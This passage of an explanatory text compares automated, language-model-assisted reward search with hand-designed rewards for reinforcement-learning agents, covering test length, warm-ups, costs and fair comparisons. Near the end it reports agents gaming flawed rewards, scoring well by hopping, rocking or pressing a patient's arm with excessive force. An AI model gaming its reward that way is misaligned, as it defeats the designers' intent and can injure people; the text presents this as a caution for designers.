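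They did this with three candidate rewards for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. The table gives the most frequent winner, with the share of repeated tests that it won. X, Y and Z stand for the three rewards:

| Training before the test | Winner after 50 more updates | Winner after 400 more updates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | X, 75% | X, 50% |
| 1,000 | Y, 100% | Z, 100% |
| 1,500 | Y, 75% | Z, 100% |
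| 2,000 | Y, 50% | Z, 100% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that such tests are informative only once the agent is competent enough. The result can also depend on the length of the test. At 1,500, Y comes out ahead on the short test and Z on the long test, and both results meet the study's standard for a reliable comparison.

The researchers then trained agents for a short warm-up with a reward that gives frequent feedback, before switching to one closer to the real task. Over eight seeds, peak success averaged 0.389, compared with 0.215 for agents that used the second reward throughout. Success at the end of training was 0.163 with the switch and 0.022 without it. But results varied so much between seeds that chance alone would produce a gap in peak success at least this large about 30 per cent of the time. Another eight runs, apparently with the same warm-up, peaked at only 0.185.

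The best schedule also depended on the candidate rewards. With one set of rewards from a language model, the warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639, but with another set, peak success rose only from 0.145 to 0.207. Automatic rules for switching rewards during training did worse than the fixed warm-up. On an easier balancing task, every method reached the maximum score, so a warm-up wasn't needed.

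This is weak evidence for any particular schedule but a good reason to distrust short tests. If a search trains each candidate only briefly, it selects rewards that help agents early in training. A person who watches only the first hour of training is likely to favor the same kind of reward.

### What a search costs

The number of training runs in a search is a product, so it grows quickly:

```
runs = candidates per generation × generations × task variants × seeds
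     =            16             ×      10     ×       2       ×   3
     = 960
```

Suppose a person instead tries 30 rewards, each taking one run and half an hour of work. Setting up the search takes 8 hours of work. A person's time costs $100 an hour and a machine's costs $3. The language model's text is cheap enough to leave out, since Wang and colleagues' comparison of three models cost about $9.49 in total.

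Screening the candidates first can reduce the computation a search needs. Each of the 160 candidates gets one run per task variant at a tenth of the full length, which takes as much computation as 32 full runs. The ten best then get all six full runs, which brings the total to the equivalent of 92 full runs.

| Method | Full runs, or equivalent | Hours of a person's work | Cost if a run takes 10 minutes | Cost if a run takes 10 hours |
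|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 | 15 | $1,515 | $2,400 |
| Full search | 960 | 8 | $1,280 | $29,600 |
| Screened search | 92 | 8 | $846 | $3,560 |

Under these assumptions, the full search costs less than hand design if a run takes under about 15 minutes, and the screened search costs less if a run takes under about 3¾ hours. However, the person in this example tests each reward only once. Testing all 30 rewards as thoroughly as the full search does would take 180 runs, and hand design would then cost $6,900 if each run took 10 hours.

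Actual searches are often smaller. Most searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained 40 agents, testing eight candidates in each of five rounds. A search took about five hours on eight processor cores for robot-arm tasks, and about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a simulated humanoid. One method, CARD, used about a tenth as much training as the others. It did worse, but by less than one would expect from the difference in computation.

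Screening rewards with short runs saves money only if it keeps the right candidates. In the key corridor, Wang and colleagues' final agents succeeded 49 per cent of the time when each test of a reward lasted 300 episodes, 40 per cent when it lasted 500, and 100 per cent when it lasted 800. These averages cover only three seeds, and success did not rise steadily with test length, so the best length is uncertain. A designer can check a short test by fully training a few of the candidates it rejected.

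Reusing an evolved reward can also spread the cost of the search. If one $29,600 search produced a reward that worked for ten robots, the search would cost $2,960 per robot, close to the $2,400 for designing each reward by hand. But a hand-designed reward might also work for all ten, at $240 per robot. Reusing only the search's set-up saves the 8 hours of work but none of the computation. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that any reward needs retesting when the learner changes.

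### What makes a comparison fair

The evolved and hand-designed rewards should get the same total amount of training, including the runs the search used to compare candidates. When Wu and colleagues gave agents with the single reward as much extra training as their tests had used, peak success rose from 0.215 to 0.339, close to the warm-up's 0.389. Success at the end of training stayed at 0.019, so extra training explained much of the gain in peak success but not the gain in final success.

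Both methods should also be allowed the same number of candidates, because the best of many will look good partly by luck. Eureka's comparison with human-written rewards didn't match the numbers. Even a few extra tries can make a large difference. On the key-and-door puzzle, Wang and colleagues had the language model write three independent rewards and kept the best after a short test. Success rose from 58.3 to 92.3 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for revision. A fair test of hand design would count every version the person tried.

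The final comparison should use a measure that neither the search nor the person optimised. If the search selected rewards by success rate and the person tuned for smooth movement, a comparison by success rate favours the search. The designer can reserve a different measure, such as energy use or ratings from people who took no part in the design, and apply it once at the end.

A comparison of evolved and hand-designed rewards should use several learning algorithms, with settings tuned separately for each reward. Otherwise it may show only which reward suits one algorithm. The candidates should also include the plain task score, which was the best reward for two of the four algorithms in Booth and colleagues' test of 107 rewards.

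*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, meets some of these conditions. It gives nearly all its methods the same number of candidates and the same training. On three of its four groups of tasks, most score-based methods select candidates by the environment's hand-written reward, but the review judges the agents by a separate measure, such as speed. On the robot-arm tasks, the same success signal is used both to select candidates and to judge the agents. Each group of tasks uses only one learner. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers chose a modest one because a stronger learner solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. A designer with a strong learner may therefore gain little from either a search or careful hand-tuning.

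The review compares automated methods only with one another, so it can't show whether they outperform a person with the same budget. It did find almost no correlation between a generated reward's performance and its similarity to the reward an expert wrote by hand. The researchers' measure of similarity ignored differences that don't affect the best policy. Five rounds of revision generally didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the hand-written ones.

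It also shows that a hand-written reward can misstate the goal. For a humanoid that was supposed to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75 per cent of the target reward, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A search that selects by such a reward will favour the same mistakes, and the people who chose the reward remain responsible for them.

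Using another model for the final judgement doesn't solve this. The review's vision-language judge was about as accurate as people on poor policies but much less accurate on good ones, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. Human review is therefore most useful near the end of a search, when the model rates all the remaining policies highly.

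### When to use each, and how to combine them

Hand design is the better choice when a few terms can describe the task, each run takes a lot of time or compute, or somebody has to justify every term to a regulator or customer. It is also better when nobody has a reliable selection criterion, because a search would find rewards that exploit the flaws in a poor one. The designer should try training longer on the plain task score before writing a more elaborate reward.

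A search is the better choice when success is easy to check but hard to learn from, runs are short, and the right balance between terms is hard to guess. It's also more attractive when performance depends heavily on the reward. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five rewards with five seeds each. On the key-and-door puzzle, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success. In Hopper, it accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in performance, so improving the learner would probably have helped more than improving the reward. Both estimates are rough, but a designer can run a small version of this test before committing to a full search.

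People often choose a reward's components and limits and let a search set the weights, as Faust and colleagues did for simulated robots and Jaderberg and colleagues did for Capture the Flag. This keeps the reward readable and the number of candidates manageable.

In the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket, suppose the thicket gives 12 units of food a day instead of 5. An agent that settles there eats 244 units before it dies on day 24, while an agent that settles in the meadow eats 216 and survives. A search for total food would therefore select the agent that dies. If the designer rejects any utility whose agent takes more than 120 points of damage, the search selects the agent that settles in the meadow, which takes 116. The designer has to decide how much damage is acceptable, but doesn't have to work out that the harm weight must now be between about 1.1 and 2 times the food weight.
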